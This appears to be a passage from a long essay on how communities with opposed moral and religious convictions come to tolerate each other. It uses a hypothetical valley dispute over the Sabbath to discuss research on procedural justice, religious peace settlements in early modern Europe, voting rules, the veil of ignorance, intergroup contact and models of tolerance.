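Voters may not notice they are making this choice. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Suthan Krishnarajan (2023) ran survey experiments in the United States and in 22 democracies worldwide. Respondents tended to see a politician's behaviour as democratic when he broke democratic rules to promote policies they wanted, and they found reasons to call it undemocratic when he broke no rules but promoted policies they disliked. If the keepers reason like this, they could close the neighbours' mill and sincerely believe they were keeping to the agreement.

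People still have some attachment to procedure, though. In *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, Reeves and Rogowski report four nationally representative surveys in which few Americans supported letting a president act alone. That support changed little over time, and it depended partly on whether respondents approved of the president and partly on what they believed about the rule of law. But the surveys asked about presidential power in general, and Prothro and Grigg's respondents supported democratic principles most when the questions were general.

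### Losers who accept the result

People often obey decisions they oppose. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?*, call it the orthodox view that the legitimacy of institutions helps explain this. Much of the evidence comes from research on procedural justice, which is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself.

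In a 1984 survey of criminal defendants, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that fair treatment predicted their satisfaction with the courts better than the outcome did. For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who had dealt with the authorities judged them largely by whether they had been able to explain their side and had been treated respectfully and impartially.

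An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested whether people value a hearing even when it cannot affect the result. Students received a target for a dull task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who had no chance to speak did. Hampshire would have approved of this preference for a hearing, but a council might exploit it by listening to the neighbours after it has already decided.

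Political scientists call it losers' consent when voters on the losing side of an election continue to accept the political system. They usually measure it by asking about satisfaction with democracy, trust in government or the fairness of the election. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory (1997) compared 11 European democracies and found that voters for losing parties were less satisfied with democracy than voters for winning parties. The gap was smaller in countries whose institutions share power between parties than in countries where the winner governs alone. This suggests that losers accept a system more easily when it leaves them some power. But dissatisfied losers may still obey, for example because they hope to win next time.

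Some researchers think that enthusiasm for fair procedure has gone too far. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) report many experiments with imaginary and real decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted made a much bigger difference.

### Why the findings differ

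The two research traditions clashed directly in 2008, when Napier and Tyler's *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* re-examined two papers by Skitka. One of these, written with Elizabeth Mullen, concerned Elián González, a young Cuban boy whose mother drowned on the way to Florida and whose relatives in Miami wanted to keep him. Skitka and Mullen had surveyed people before and after federal agents took him from his relatives' house, and again after he went back to Cuba with his father. They had concluded that people with strong moral convictions judged fairness mostly by where the boy ended up. Napier and Tyler argued that procedural justice still influenced these people.

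In their reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) stressed the difference between what people thought of the procedure before a decision and what they thought afterwards. This matters because a disappointed person may look for faults in the procedure. Suppose a judge rules against the mill, and a later survey finds that people who reject the ruling also think the hearing was unfair. They may have rejected the ruling because the hearing seemed unfair, or they may think worse of the hearing because they disliked the ruling. Asking about the hearing before the judge rules avoids this problem. Much of the survey evidence for procedural justice came from people who already knew the result. Experiments such as the one with the students have less of this weakness, because the researchers decided who got a hearing.

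The stakes also differed. Someone who gets a speeding ticket loses money but seldom thinks that paying it would make him party to a serious wrong. Many studies of procedural justice didn't measure whether people saw the issue in moral terms, so their results may mostly describe people who didn't. To see how this could explain the disagreement, suppose that people rate their acceptance of a decision from 0 to 10, and that a fair hearing always adds 2 points. Getting the preferred result adds 1 point for people without moral convictions about the issue and 6 for people with them. A researcher who studies traffic fines will then find that procedure matters more than outcome, and one who studies abortion will find the reverse, even though the hearing adds 2 points in both cases.

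The charity experiment doesn't fit this calculation so neatly. Having a say made the procedure, but not the outcome, seem fairer to people with strong convictions. These are separate judgements, and someone can think the judge listened well, the ruling is wicked and he should obey it anyway. Researchers who study moral conviction often ask about the fairness of the outcome, while those who study procedural justice more often ask about satisfaction with the authorities or obedience to the law. Obedience matters most for the valley, because the agreement doesn't require the keepers to approve of a ruling that lets their neighbours plough.

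Outcomes and procedures may also support obedience in separate ways. Bowers and Robinson, two law professors, distinguish a criminal justice system's legitimacy, which comes from fair procedures, from its moral credibility, which comes from punishing people as the community thinks they deserve. Research suggests that each helps the system work. A court in the valley could earn legitimacy from both communities through fair hearings, but it could hardly earn moral credibility from both on the Sabbath question, because any ruling would seem unjust to one of them.

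Separate calendars would at least bring fewer of these questions before a court. Each ruling a council makes for the whole valley tests the loyalty of the side with the stronger convictions. A fair hearing will probably reassure that side's moderate members more than its most committed ones. But in the Supreme Court case, some people rejected even a ruling that let others differ, so fewer rulings wouldn't satisfy every keeper.

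Moral conviction could help the agreement if people felt it about the agreement itself. Skitka and colleagues report that people with strong moral convictions resist pressure from a majority, even when they must dissent publicly. The forty tolerant keepers might resist the preacher in the same way if they thought forcing anyone to rest was wrong, not merely unwise. The experiments were about convictions on issues such as abortion, so they don't show how many people see a procedure as a moral matter, or what people do when they believe both that God forbids Sabbath ploughing and that stopping it by force is wicked.

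## How stalemate and uncertainty about who will rule produce agreement

The tolerant keepers might protect the agreement because they think it wrong to force anyone to rest. But communities that regarded each other's worship as an insult to God have also signed agreements to leave each other alone, some of them after trying to win and failing. People may also accept common rules because they can't tell who will be in power in twenty years. Neither motive requires valuing tolerance, so either might persuade a keeper who agrees with everything the preacher says to keep the agreement.

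### Three settlements after religious wars

In 1547 the Catholic emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of several hundred territories in central Europe. Five years later a new revolt forced him to flee across the Alps. Under the Peace of Augsburg (1555), each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his own lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and move, and some self-governing cities had to keep both faiths. The peace gave princes more protection than it gave ordinary believers, and it left out Calvinists and Anabaptists. It held for sixty-three years, until a Protestant revolt in Bohemia began the Thirty Years' War in 1618. By then several princes were Calvinists and the two sides were quarrelling over church lands.

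In France, Catholics and Calvinists, called Huguenots, fought eight wars between 1562 and 1598. Henry IV, who had led the Huguenots before he became a Catholic to secure the throne, ended the wars with the Edict of Nantes. The edict let Huguenots worship publicly in certain places and hold office. The king also let them keep garrisons in scores of fortified towns, so they didn't have to rely on his word. In 1628 his son took La Rochelle, the strongest of these towns, after a long siege. He disarmed the others a year later but let the Huguenots go on worshipping. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, ordered the destruction of Huguenot churches and forbade ordinary Huguenots to emigrate, though well over 100,000 did.

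The Peace of Westphalia (1648) ended the Thirty Years' War and extended the protections of the Peace of Augsburg to Calvinists. In most of the Empire, it also fixed public worship as it had been in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects convert too. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. On religious questions, Catholics and Protestants in the imperial assembly could meet separately and then had to reach an agreement, so neither side could outvote the other. The Habsburgs kept most of their own lands out of these arrangements, and smaller sects got no protection anywhere. The settlement lasted until the Empire dissolved in 1806.

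The keepers' elders would set the calendar for everyone on their bank under terms like Augsburg's, and a farmer who objected could sell his fields and cross the river. Terms like Westphalia's would let him keep ploughing on the Sabbath if his family had done so in some agreed year, whatever the elders came to believe.

### Exhaustion, stalemate and local habits

A common explanation for these settlements is that both sides were exhausted. Le Mans University's *Religious stalemate and precedence of political exit strategies* argues that talks between theologians had failed everywhere and force had proved useless, leaving only a political peace that people at the time regarded as temporary. One of these talks, the Colloquy of Poissy in 1561, failed because neither camp would give way, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history.

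Exhaustion can't be the whole explanation, because tired armies recover. The French made peace after each of their first seven religious wars and then fought again. Whether either side still expects to win probably matters more. The historian Wayne Te Brake, summarising his research for History News Network, writes that wars with a clear winner, such as the civil wars in England, Scotland and Ireland, also led to lasting religious peace. But people in those places grudgingly accepted that one religious group would dominate the rest, so the losers got no plan for living as equals.

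The Huguenots' history partly supports this view. They won their rights by edict while they had an army, and the crown revoked the edict after disarming them. But the revocation came fifty-six years after the disarmament, so a loss of strength doesn't immediately end an agreement.

Religious peace took many forms, of which equality was only one. Wallace (2018), reviewing Te Brake's *Religious War and Religious Peace in Early Modern Europe*, mentions nearly fifty cases. In parts of Switzerland and the Empire, the authorities recognised several faiths on equal terms. In England after 1689, most Protestants outside the official church could worship but not take part in politics. In Ireland, people practised a forbidden faith in secret.

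Other historians have looked less at treaties and more at how ordinary people lived with neighbours they thought were heretics. Renick (2009), in *Divided by Faith*, a review of Benjamin Kaplan's book of that title, gives several of Kaplan's examples:

- From the 1570s, France had courts with judges from both faiths to settle disputes between Catholics and Protestants.
- Dutch neighbourhoods had statutes that forbade neighbours to insult or threaten one another.
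- In Friesland, some mixed couples agreed to baptise their sons in the Reformed church and their daughters in the Catholic one, or the other way round.

People also avoided offending each other by moving worship out of sight. First Things' *Protestants and Catholics* describes Protestants who walked outside a Catholic city's walls to worship, and Dutch Catholics who worshipped in hidden churches that everybody knew about. The keepers could similarly plant a row of trees between the prayer house and the fields.

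The people Kaplan describes needed such devices because they thought as the preacher does. According to History News Network's *Benjamin J. Kaplan*, they believed God's anger at heresy could bring a flood or a famine on the whole town. Kaplan also argues that toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750, which conflicts with the view that the wars taught Europeans to be tolerant. His examples show that intolerant people can live together for generations, but the habits that let them do so could fail. In 1607 in Biberach, a German city where both faiths had legal recognition, a priest disrupted a Protestant service by running up and down and chattering loudly. When he did it again the next day, members of the congregation beat him badly.

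### From a walled street to a common law

In *The Trouble in Getting to Denmark* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama reject the exhaustion explanation. They also doubt that new ideas explain the change, since writers were already defending religious freedom in the sixteenth century and hardly any rulers listened. They look instead at how states governed, and distinguish identity rules, which treat people differently according to their religion, rank or birth, from general rules, which apply to everyone alike.

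*Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the first chapter of Johnson and Koyama's book *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), describes the Jews of Frankfurt around 1600. The city confined them to a single street, a quarter of a mile long and twelve feet wide. They had to wear a yellow ring and couldn't leave at night or on Christian holidays. But they also elected their own leaders and lived under many of their own laws, and the community grew from 260 people in 1543 to 2,700 in 1613. A year later the city temporarily expelled them. Johnson and Koyama call this conditional toleration, because the authorities put up with a group while it suited them and could change their minds.

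Their argument has four steps:

1. A state with few officials can't easily tax and judge everyone directly. It is cheaper to sell privileges to groups and let each group govern its own members. The church tells people to obey the ruler, and in return he enforces its doctrines.
2. A ruler who governs this way has less reason to build his own courts and tax offices, so the state stays weak.
3. From the sixteenth century, war became more expensive, and states that raised more tax defeated those that didn't. As rulers built up their own administrations, separate rules for every group got in the way.
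4. After the Reformation, rulers tried repeatedly to restore a single faith. When this failed, many of them gave up on identity rules and applied the same laws to everyone.

On this account, greater state capacity, the ability to raise taxes and enforce rules, made religious freedom possible. This freedom differs from the kind the Jews of Frankfurt had. In 1782 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II abolished special dress and a special tax for Jews in his lands. He also made Jews attend secular schools, take family names and accept limits on their rabbis' courts. Many didn't welcome this. But a community that runs its own courts can be harsh to its members. In Barcelona in 1280, a Jewish assembly condemned a youth to death for criticising Judaism, and the Christian state executed him. Kukathas's islands resemble the older system, except that people are free to leave, so someone who wants that kind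 of pluralism might see Joseph's reforms as a defeat.

Rulers can also use state capacity to persecute. Louis XIV had a much stronger state than Henry IV and used it to destroy the Huguenots' churches, while Poland had a weak state and saw little religious persecution. Johnson and Koyama accept that strong states don't have to be liberal, and mention the horrors of the twentieth century. They answer the French case by pointing out that Louis failed, since Protestants survived in France and an edict gave them some recognition in 1787.

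Two replies question whether state capacity was the cause. Hans Eicholz argues in Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019) that the cause was competition among princes, churches and cities, and later among states. James Robinson, in Cato Unbound's *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church* (2019), thinks it is hard to separate the argument from everything else that was distinctive about this part of the world. England is a difficult case for Johnson and Koyama, since its rulers kept an official church and tried to make it more manageable. With only a few countries to compare, historians may never settle the question. The explanations also fit different stages. Stalemate helps explain why enemies signed a peace, and local habits help explain how they lived under it. State capacity seems most useful for explaining why a permission that rulers granted to groups later became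 a right of individuals.

### Choosing rules before knowing who will use them

A stalemate lasts only while neither side can win. People who have never fought may still agree on rules if they can't predict who will benefit from them. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1999), first published in 1962, distinguishes between choosing a rule for making decisions and making a particular decision under it. A farmer who votes on this year's dam knows whether his field will flood. But when he helps decide how many votes any future dam should need, he can't tell which side he will be on in thirty years. So even if he is selfish, he has a reason to pick a rule he could tolerate on either side.

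When a voting rule requires more votes to pass a proposal, a person has fewer harmful decisions imposed on him, but winning enough people over takes longer. He should choose the rule that gives the lowest total of the harm and the time spent, as in these invented figures.

| Votes needed | Harm from imposed decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 10 | 2 | 12 |
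| Three quarters | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Everyone | 0 | 20 | 20 |

For dams, he would choose three quarters. If imposed decisions about religion would hurt him six times as much, the totals would be 62, 29 and 20, so he would want those decisions to need everyone's consent. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if reaching decisions took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity, because nobody could then make him worse off against his will.

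This route to pluralism is attractive, but it depends on people being uncertain. Everyone in the valley may be unsure about future dams, but if eighty of the hundred adults are keepers, everyone knows who would win a vote on the Sabbath. Under majority rule, the keepers expect no harm from imposed decisions about rest, so their total cost is only 2. They would agree to the rule for dams but refuse to require unanimity on the Sabbath. Unanimity also favours whatever arrangement already exists. In a valley that started with a compulsory Sabbath, one keeper could block its repeal for as long as he lived.

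### Why losers wait

Once there is a rule for choosing rulers, the losers still have to obey it. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski asked why they would, starting with a system in which a coin toss decides who governs. The toss gives nobody a reason to govern well, and no loser thinks it reveals the will of the people. Yet losers may accept the result if they have a good enough chance of winning later, and winners may hold the next toss because cancelling it could provoke a rebellion.

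Suppose that ruling the valley is worth 1 a year, and that people value each year at 0.9 of the one before. A prize every year for ever, starting now, is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Starting next year, it is worth 9. The neighbours have just lost an election and have a 0.4 chance of winning each later one. They can wait or revolt:

- Waiting is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.
- A revolt costs 1 and has a 0.4 chance of making them rulers for good, starting now. It is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

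So they wait. If their chance of winning each election falls to 0.2 while their chance in a revolt stays the same, waiting is worth only 1.8, so revolting is better for them. They are indifferent between waiting and revolting when their electoral chance is one third.

Patience can make these losers more likely to revolt. Suppose they value each year at only 0.7 times the one before and have the 0.2 chance of winning elections. Waiting is worth about 0.47 to them and revolt about 0.33, so they don't revolt. Permanent rule is worth more to people who care more about the distant future, and a community that thinks about its grandchildren's salvation probably cares a great deal about that future.

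Instead of holding elections, the two sides could sign a contract dividing power according to their strength, as in the bargains over land, but Przeworski explains that no contract can cover every situation. Someone has to decide the unforeseen questions, and a permanent ruler could use that power to weaken his opponents until the contract was worthless. Letting power change hands through elections prevents this. He also thinks that votes show roughly who would fight on which side, so losers can see the risk of rebelling and winners can see the risk of taking too much. Votes are a less reliable guide when wars depend on professionals and weapons, because a small group may then be stronger than its share of the vote.

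Some of the evidence fits his account. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years. But national income mattered much more. Up to the time he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with an average income above $6,055 in 1985 dollars. In a related article, *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, Przeworski concludes that interests are enough to explain obedience and that cultural explanations are very unlikely. This conclusion seems too strong for disputes like the one over the Sabbath, because losers with strong moral convictions may care about much more than their turn in office.

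The first handover is especially difficult. In LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), Przeworski notes that rulers give up office when they believe their opponents would do the same. Where no ruler has ever lost an election and stepped down, they have no basis for this belief, and defeat might mean prison or death. The calculation above leaves this fear out. The neighbours would expect to gain nothing by waiting if they thought the keepers would cancel every later election.

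### Minorities who never win

A permanent minority is in the same position even if every election is honest. If the eighty keepers always vote together, the twenty neighbours will lose every vote about the Sabbath, so they gain nothing by waiting. With the figures above, they do better to revolt whenever their chance of success is more than 10 percent. If it is lower, they will obey only because they are weak.

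The neighbours could instead be guaranteed part of the prize whoever wins. If they get 0.3 every year, starting now, the guarantee is worth 3 to them, as much as a revolt with a 0.4 chance of success. Separate calendars could serve as this guarantee if choosing when to work their own fields is worth 0.3 times as much to the neighbours as ruling the whole valley. The keepers would have good reason to leave the calendars alone, because they would keep 0.7 a year, or 7 in total. If they withdrew the guarantee and had to fight, they too would lose 1 by fighting, and could expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

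But if the neighbours' chance of winning a revolt falls to 0.1, the keepers can expect 8 even if withdrawing the guarantee leads to a fight, so they gain by breaking their promise. The Huguenots were in this position after 1629. They were never going to outnumber French Catholics, and without their fortresses they could no longer put up a serious fight if the edict was revoked.

Westphalia protected minorities differently, by having the two faiths meet separately on religious questions so that the larger could not outvote the smaller. But both faiths had powerful princes in the Empire to back them. The twenty farmers don't, so they might do better to offer their votes to one side when the keepers quarrel over water, and ask for their calendar in return. They would then be a permanent minority only on the Sabbath question. They would lose this bargaining power if a preacher persuaded the keepers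 to vote as one on everything.

### The veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists their social status, race, gender and abilities among the things they don't know. In Rawls's account, they also don't know their religion or their idea of a good life. He argued that they would insist on equal liberty of conscience, since each of them might belong to a persecuted minority.

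Buchanan and Tullock's farmer doesn't know what will happen to him, so his uncertainty can influence what he does. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people set aside facts they do know to test whether a principle is fair. A keeper may agree that he would choose separate calendars if he didn't know which side of the river he came from. But he does know, and he may think he shouldn't set aside God's commandment when deciding whether to obey it.

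Experimenters can still create a small amount of real ignorance and see what people choose. In research that the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer published as *Choosing Justice* (1992), they used groups of five undergraduates, as Angry Bear's *Rawls Part III* (2003) describes. The students studied several principles for distributing income, discussed them and tried to agree on one. Only afterwards did they learn, by chance, which income class they were in, and the researchers paid them accordingly. The principles included these four:

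- Make the lowest income as high as possible, which was close to Rawls's own proposal.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Groups could usually agree, and they overwhelmingly chose a high average income with a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum is $10,000, a distribution with a lowest income of $11,000 and an average of $30,000 is better under this principle than one with a lowest income of $13,000 and an average of $22,000, but worse under Rawls's principle. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014), Rawls later accepted a principle of this kind as a reasonable alternative to his own, though he still thought his own the most reasonable.

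In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, which most participants took for humans. Some fields had many more trees than others. The assistant could either help the players in the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the best ones. Some participants chose between these principles before they knew which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards.

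Participants who didn't know their field were more likely to help the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of doing so were about nine times as high, but that estimate was rough. In two larger studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Not knowing their field had no clear effect when the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them. When participants explained their choices, talk of fairness predicted what they had chosen much better than their attitudes to risk or their politics did.

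The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field, so sticking to that principle would reduce their own harvest. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field stuck to it, compared with 30 percent of those who had known. This suggests that people can remain attached to a principle after learning that it works against them, as any lasting agreement requires. But the second round was hypothetical, and the most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50.

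The two sets of experiments also support different principles. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two options, so nobody could choose a high total with a guaranteed minimum, the kind of principle Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had preferred. Weidinger's team told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they had studied a very specific situation in which an AI distributes benefits.

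These results are about how people share something they all want. The students and the tree harvesters differed in luck, not in their ideas of how to live, and none of them thought it was a sin for someone else to pick a tree. To test pluralism, researchers would need to have people with strong convictions choose a rule before they knew whether their side would be in the majority, and then see whether they kept to it when it protected conduct they thought was wrong.

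Historical cases in which a majority might split come closer to such a test. In the 1640s, English Presbyterians and Independents fought on the same side against Charles I. After they won, they quarrelled over whether everyone should belong to a single Presbyterian church, and in 1648 the army, where the Independents were strong, expelled many of its opponents from Parliament. The keepers could divide in the same way over which day is the true Sabbath. A keeper who expects that quarrel has a reason to deny the council any power over the calendar, even while keepers hold every seat.

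## How upbringing, contact and imitation spread tolerance

A Sabbath keeper who leaves his neighbours alone because he fears a split among his own people still wants the whole valley to rest on the Sabbath. If that fear passes, he may stop leaving them alone. The neighbours would be safer if the keepers came to want something else, or at least got used to leaving other people's fields alone. People might change this way by growing up under the agreement, working with the other side, or copying those who benefit from it.

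### From a truce to a principle

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls describes how a truce could become an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for reasons from their own worldviews. He calls the stage in between a constitutional consensus. At that stage, people accept elections and basic political rights on principle, and no longer just to keep the peace. But they have no shared idea of justice behind these principles, and they still disagree about many rights outside politics.

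On Rawls's account, a society reaches this middle stage mostly because its constitution works. People first accept it reluctantly, to end a conflict. Because most people's beliefs are loose, they can grow attached to the constitution before they notice any clash with their religion. Public reasons, fixed basic liberties and a politics that rewards compromising with opponents all help. When people see others deliberately doing their part, they come to trust them, and this trust grows the longer cooperation succeeds.

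Other pressures also extend the agreement. A group that wants to pass a law has to win votes from outsiders, so it needs reasons that don't depend on its own scripture. After years of this, its members may develop an idea of justice that outsiders can share. Judges also need one to interpret the constitution. People discover that a right to vote is worth little without freedom of conscience or enough to live on. Children who have never known another system are less likely to see it as a concession. Rawls wanted their education to cover their constitutional rights, so that they know, for example, that leaving their religion is not a crime.

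Rawls told this story to show that an overlapping consensus is possible, not that it is likely, and the process can stall at either stage. Trust grows only if cooperation goes well, and people who remember a massacre may never trust each other enough to start. Time alone doesn't help much either. The Peace of Augsburg lasted two generations and still ended in war.

The later stage depends on groups needing each other's votes. A keeper majority that votes as one doesn't need the neighbours' votes, so it never has to learn to argue in terms they accept. Rawls also thought a full overlapping consensus was probably out of reach if rival ideas of justice serve deeply opposed economic interests and no constitution can overcome that conflict.

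### Habits without a shared theory

Agreement on principles may matter less than Rawls supposed. *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992), by the philosopher Amélie Rorty, argues that people don't have to interpret common principles the same way or commit to them by an act of will. The principles only need to shape habits and institutions so that people cooperate in practice. Rorty thinks some principles are best left ambiguous, and that some serious moral conflicts are failures of practical cooperation more than disputes about which theory is true.

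Rorty takes from Hume the strategy of getting people to cooperate by starting with projects they want for different reasons. For instance, some keepers may need a bridge to reach the prayer house, while their neighbours need it to take hay to market. As they repair it together, they may come to understand each other well enough to agree on rules for the work. They may later want to preserve the cooperation itself, and with even more luck their other aims may begin to overlap. Rorty admits that all this takes luck. She also notes that work changes what people pay attention to. Even indifferent teachers, for example, learn to recognise boredom in a face. Similarly, a keeper who spends ten years on the bridge committee might get used to asking when the neighbours need to move their hay.

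This demands much less of the keepers than Rawls does, because they never have to decide that separate calendars are just. There is some evidence that behaviour can change in this way before beliefs do. In Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some communities listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation, and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' ideas of what was normal in their community, and some of their behaviour, but changed their personal beliefs little.

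But people who tolerate ploughing only out of habit have no answer when a preacher asks why they allow it. An ambiguous agreement can also fail at a bad moment. Suppose both communities promise to "respect the Sabbath". The neighbours mean that they will be quiet during prayers, but the Sabbath keepers think they mean no work within earshot. The misunderstanding goes unnoticed until someone builds a mill loud enough for the keepers to hear.

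### Working and playing together

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice when their members meet as equals, work together towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp (2006) tested this idea by combining 515 studies, with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. People with more contact were less prejudiced in 94 percent of the samples. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The link was stronger in studies that met Allport's conditions, but it usually appeared even without them.

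Most of these studies were surveys, and people who are less prejudiced may simply seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp found an even stronger link in experiments, which counts against this explanation. Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green (2019) then reviewed the only 27 studies they found that assigned people to contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. Most found that contact reduces prejudice. The average effect was about 0.39 standard deviations, enough to make a typical participant less prejudiced than about 65 percent of people without the contact. The effect was weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. No study had tested whether contact reduces such prejudice in adults over 25, and most of the people on the valley's council would be older than that.

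The political scientist Salma Mousa (2020) ran an experiment with Christian adults in northern Iraq, many of whom distrusted their Muslim neighbours after Islamic State had driven Christians from their homes. She organised football leagues for Christian amateur teams and randomly gave each team either three more Christian players or three Muslim players. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and 49 points more likely to train with Muslims six months after the league ended.

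The effect mostly did not extend beyond football. Christians from mixed teams were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not change consistently. Working on a mixed bridge crew in the valley might similarly lead keepers to work with other neighbours on next year's repairs without changing what they think of Sabbath ploughing.

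That could still be enough for the agreement, which is about what the keepers do. But these studies provide little evidence about toleration, which requires objecting to what one tolerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes acceptance without an objection as indifference or affirmation. Contact may work partly by removing objections. That would make peace easier to keep, but it would also confirm the preacher's fears. If keepers who make friends across the river start to think the Sabbath is optional, he has a reason to forbid the mixed crew.

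### When tolerance pays

People who gain nothing from contact have little reason to continue it. In *The Conditions of Tolerance*, Ryan Muldoon, Michael Borgida and Michael Cuffaro look for self-interested reasons to tolerate people who are different. They begin with the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which two parties can both gain from exchange even if one is better at everything.

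For example, a Sabbath-keeper can make 6 cheeses or 3 baskets in a day, and his neighbour, who breaks the Sabbath, can make 2 cheeses or 2 baskets. If each spends five days on cheese and five on baskets, the keeper has 30 cheeses and 15 baskets, and the neighbour has 10 of each. If instead the neighbour makes only baskets, and the keeper makes cheese for eight days and baskets for two, the neighbour has 20 baskets and the keeper has 48 cheeses and 6 baskets. The keeper can then buy 10 baskets for 15 cheeses, which leaves him with 33 cheeses and 16 baskets, and the neighbour with 15 cheeses and 10 baskets. A keeper who refuses to trade with Sabbath-breakers gives up 3 cheeses and a basket.

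This simple model implies that people always have a reason to be as tolerant as possible, which doesn't match how they behave. Muldoon and his colleagues therefore built a second model, in which two people can form a partnership only if they are tolerant enough of each other. Cerqueti, Correani and Garofalo (2013), in *Economic Interactions and Social Tolerance*, summarise the conditions under which this model gives people a reason to become more tolerant: the population must be diverse, people must care about material gains, and each person must have only a few of the society's skills. For example, a farm that makes its own cheese, baskets, cloth and tools doesn't need the people across the river. A uniformly intolerant society also has trouble changing, because its members have no tolerant example to learn from.

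Cerqueti and colleagues are less hopeful. In their model, members of a richer group and a poorer group meet at random to do business. Two people from different groups make a deal only if both are tolerant. Each then suffers a loss for betraying their identity, which the model sets equal to what they would earn from a deal within their own group. They also suffer from the disapproval of intolerant people. Tolerance or intolerance spreads depending on which leaves people better off.

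Suppose a deal between two keepers earns each 10, and a deal between two neighbours earns each 4. After subtracting the loss of identity, a mixed deal earns the keeper 12 and the neighbour 6, so each is 2 better off. Suppose also that disapproval reduces each one's payoff from the mixed deal by 4 × (1 − the product of the shares of the two groups that are tolerant).

- If 80 percent of each group is tolerant, disapproval costs 4 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.44. Mixed deals still pay, so tolerance spreads.
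- If 60 percent of each group is tolerant, disapproval costs 4 × (1 − 0.36) = 2.56. Mixed deals lose money, and tolerance declines until at least one group has no tolerant members left.

If the two parties split the 18 equally, the keeper gets 9, which is less than the 10 he loses in identity, so intolerance spreads. Cerqueti and colleagues conclude that a fair split can undermine tolerance, and that cultural integration should come before economic integration. This conclusion depends heavily on how they measure the loss of identity. If a keeper lost only 5 by dealing with a neighbour, he would still gain 4 from an equal split, before subtracting anything for disapproval.

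In both models, as in the simulation by Choi and Bowles, tolerance is only a willingness to deal with outsiders. *Diversity, toleration and recent social contract theory* similarly criticises Muldoon's later work for tending to reduce the benefits of cooperation to gains from trade.

### Copying people who do well

In *Diversity, tolerance, and the social contract*, Bruner (2014) simulates people who copy successful behavior without thinking about morality. They play the stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag if they both go after it, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less.

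Each of 100 people has a trait, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance level. A person hunts stag with anyone whose trait differs from his by less than his tolerance level, and hunts hare with everyone else. Each round, he meets ten partners. He then compares his total with another person's and, if his is lower, copies that person's trait and tolerance level.

In all 1,000 runs of the basic model, everyone ended up hunting stag with everyone else, but they got there by becoming alike. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. A very tolerant person who hunts stag with all ten partners, only five of whom cooperate, gets 15. A less tolerant person who hunts stag with the five willing partners and hare with the rest gets 20. The more tolerant person therefore copies the less tolerant one, and a cluster of similar people grows as others join it.

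Once everyone is in the cluster, intolerance is no longer an advantage. Someone who refuses to hunt stag with three of his ten partners earns 24, while the others earn 30. Bruner started a population with a tolerance level of 0.01 and let people's levels change at random from time to time. After 500 generations, the average was 0.624. When traits could also change at random, they slowly spread out again, because people with unusual traits could now find partners. Tolerance has to rise gradually, because anyone who is much more tolerant than the people he meets will often hunt stag alone.

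The results are worse when people can't easily change their traits. Bruner varied the chance that someone who copied a more successful person would also take on that person's trait, and counted how many runs first formed a cluster and then became diverse.

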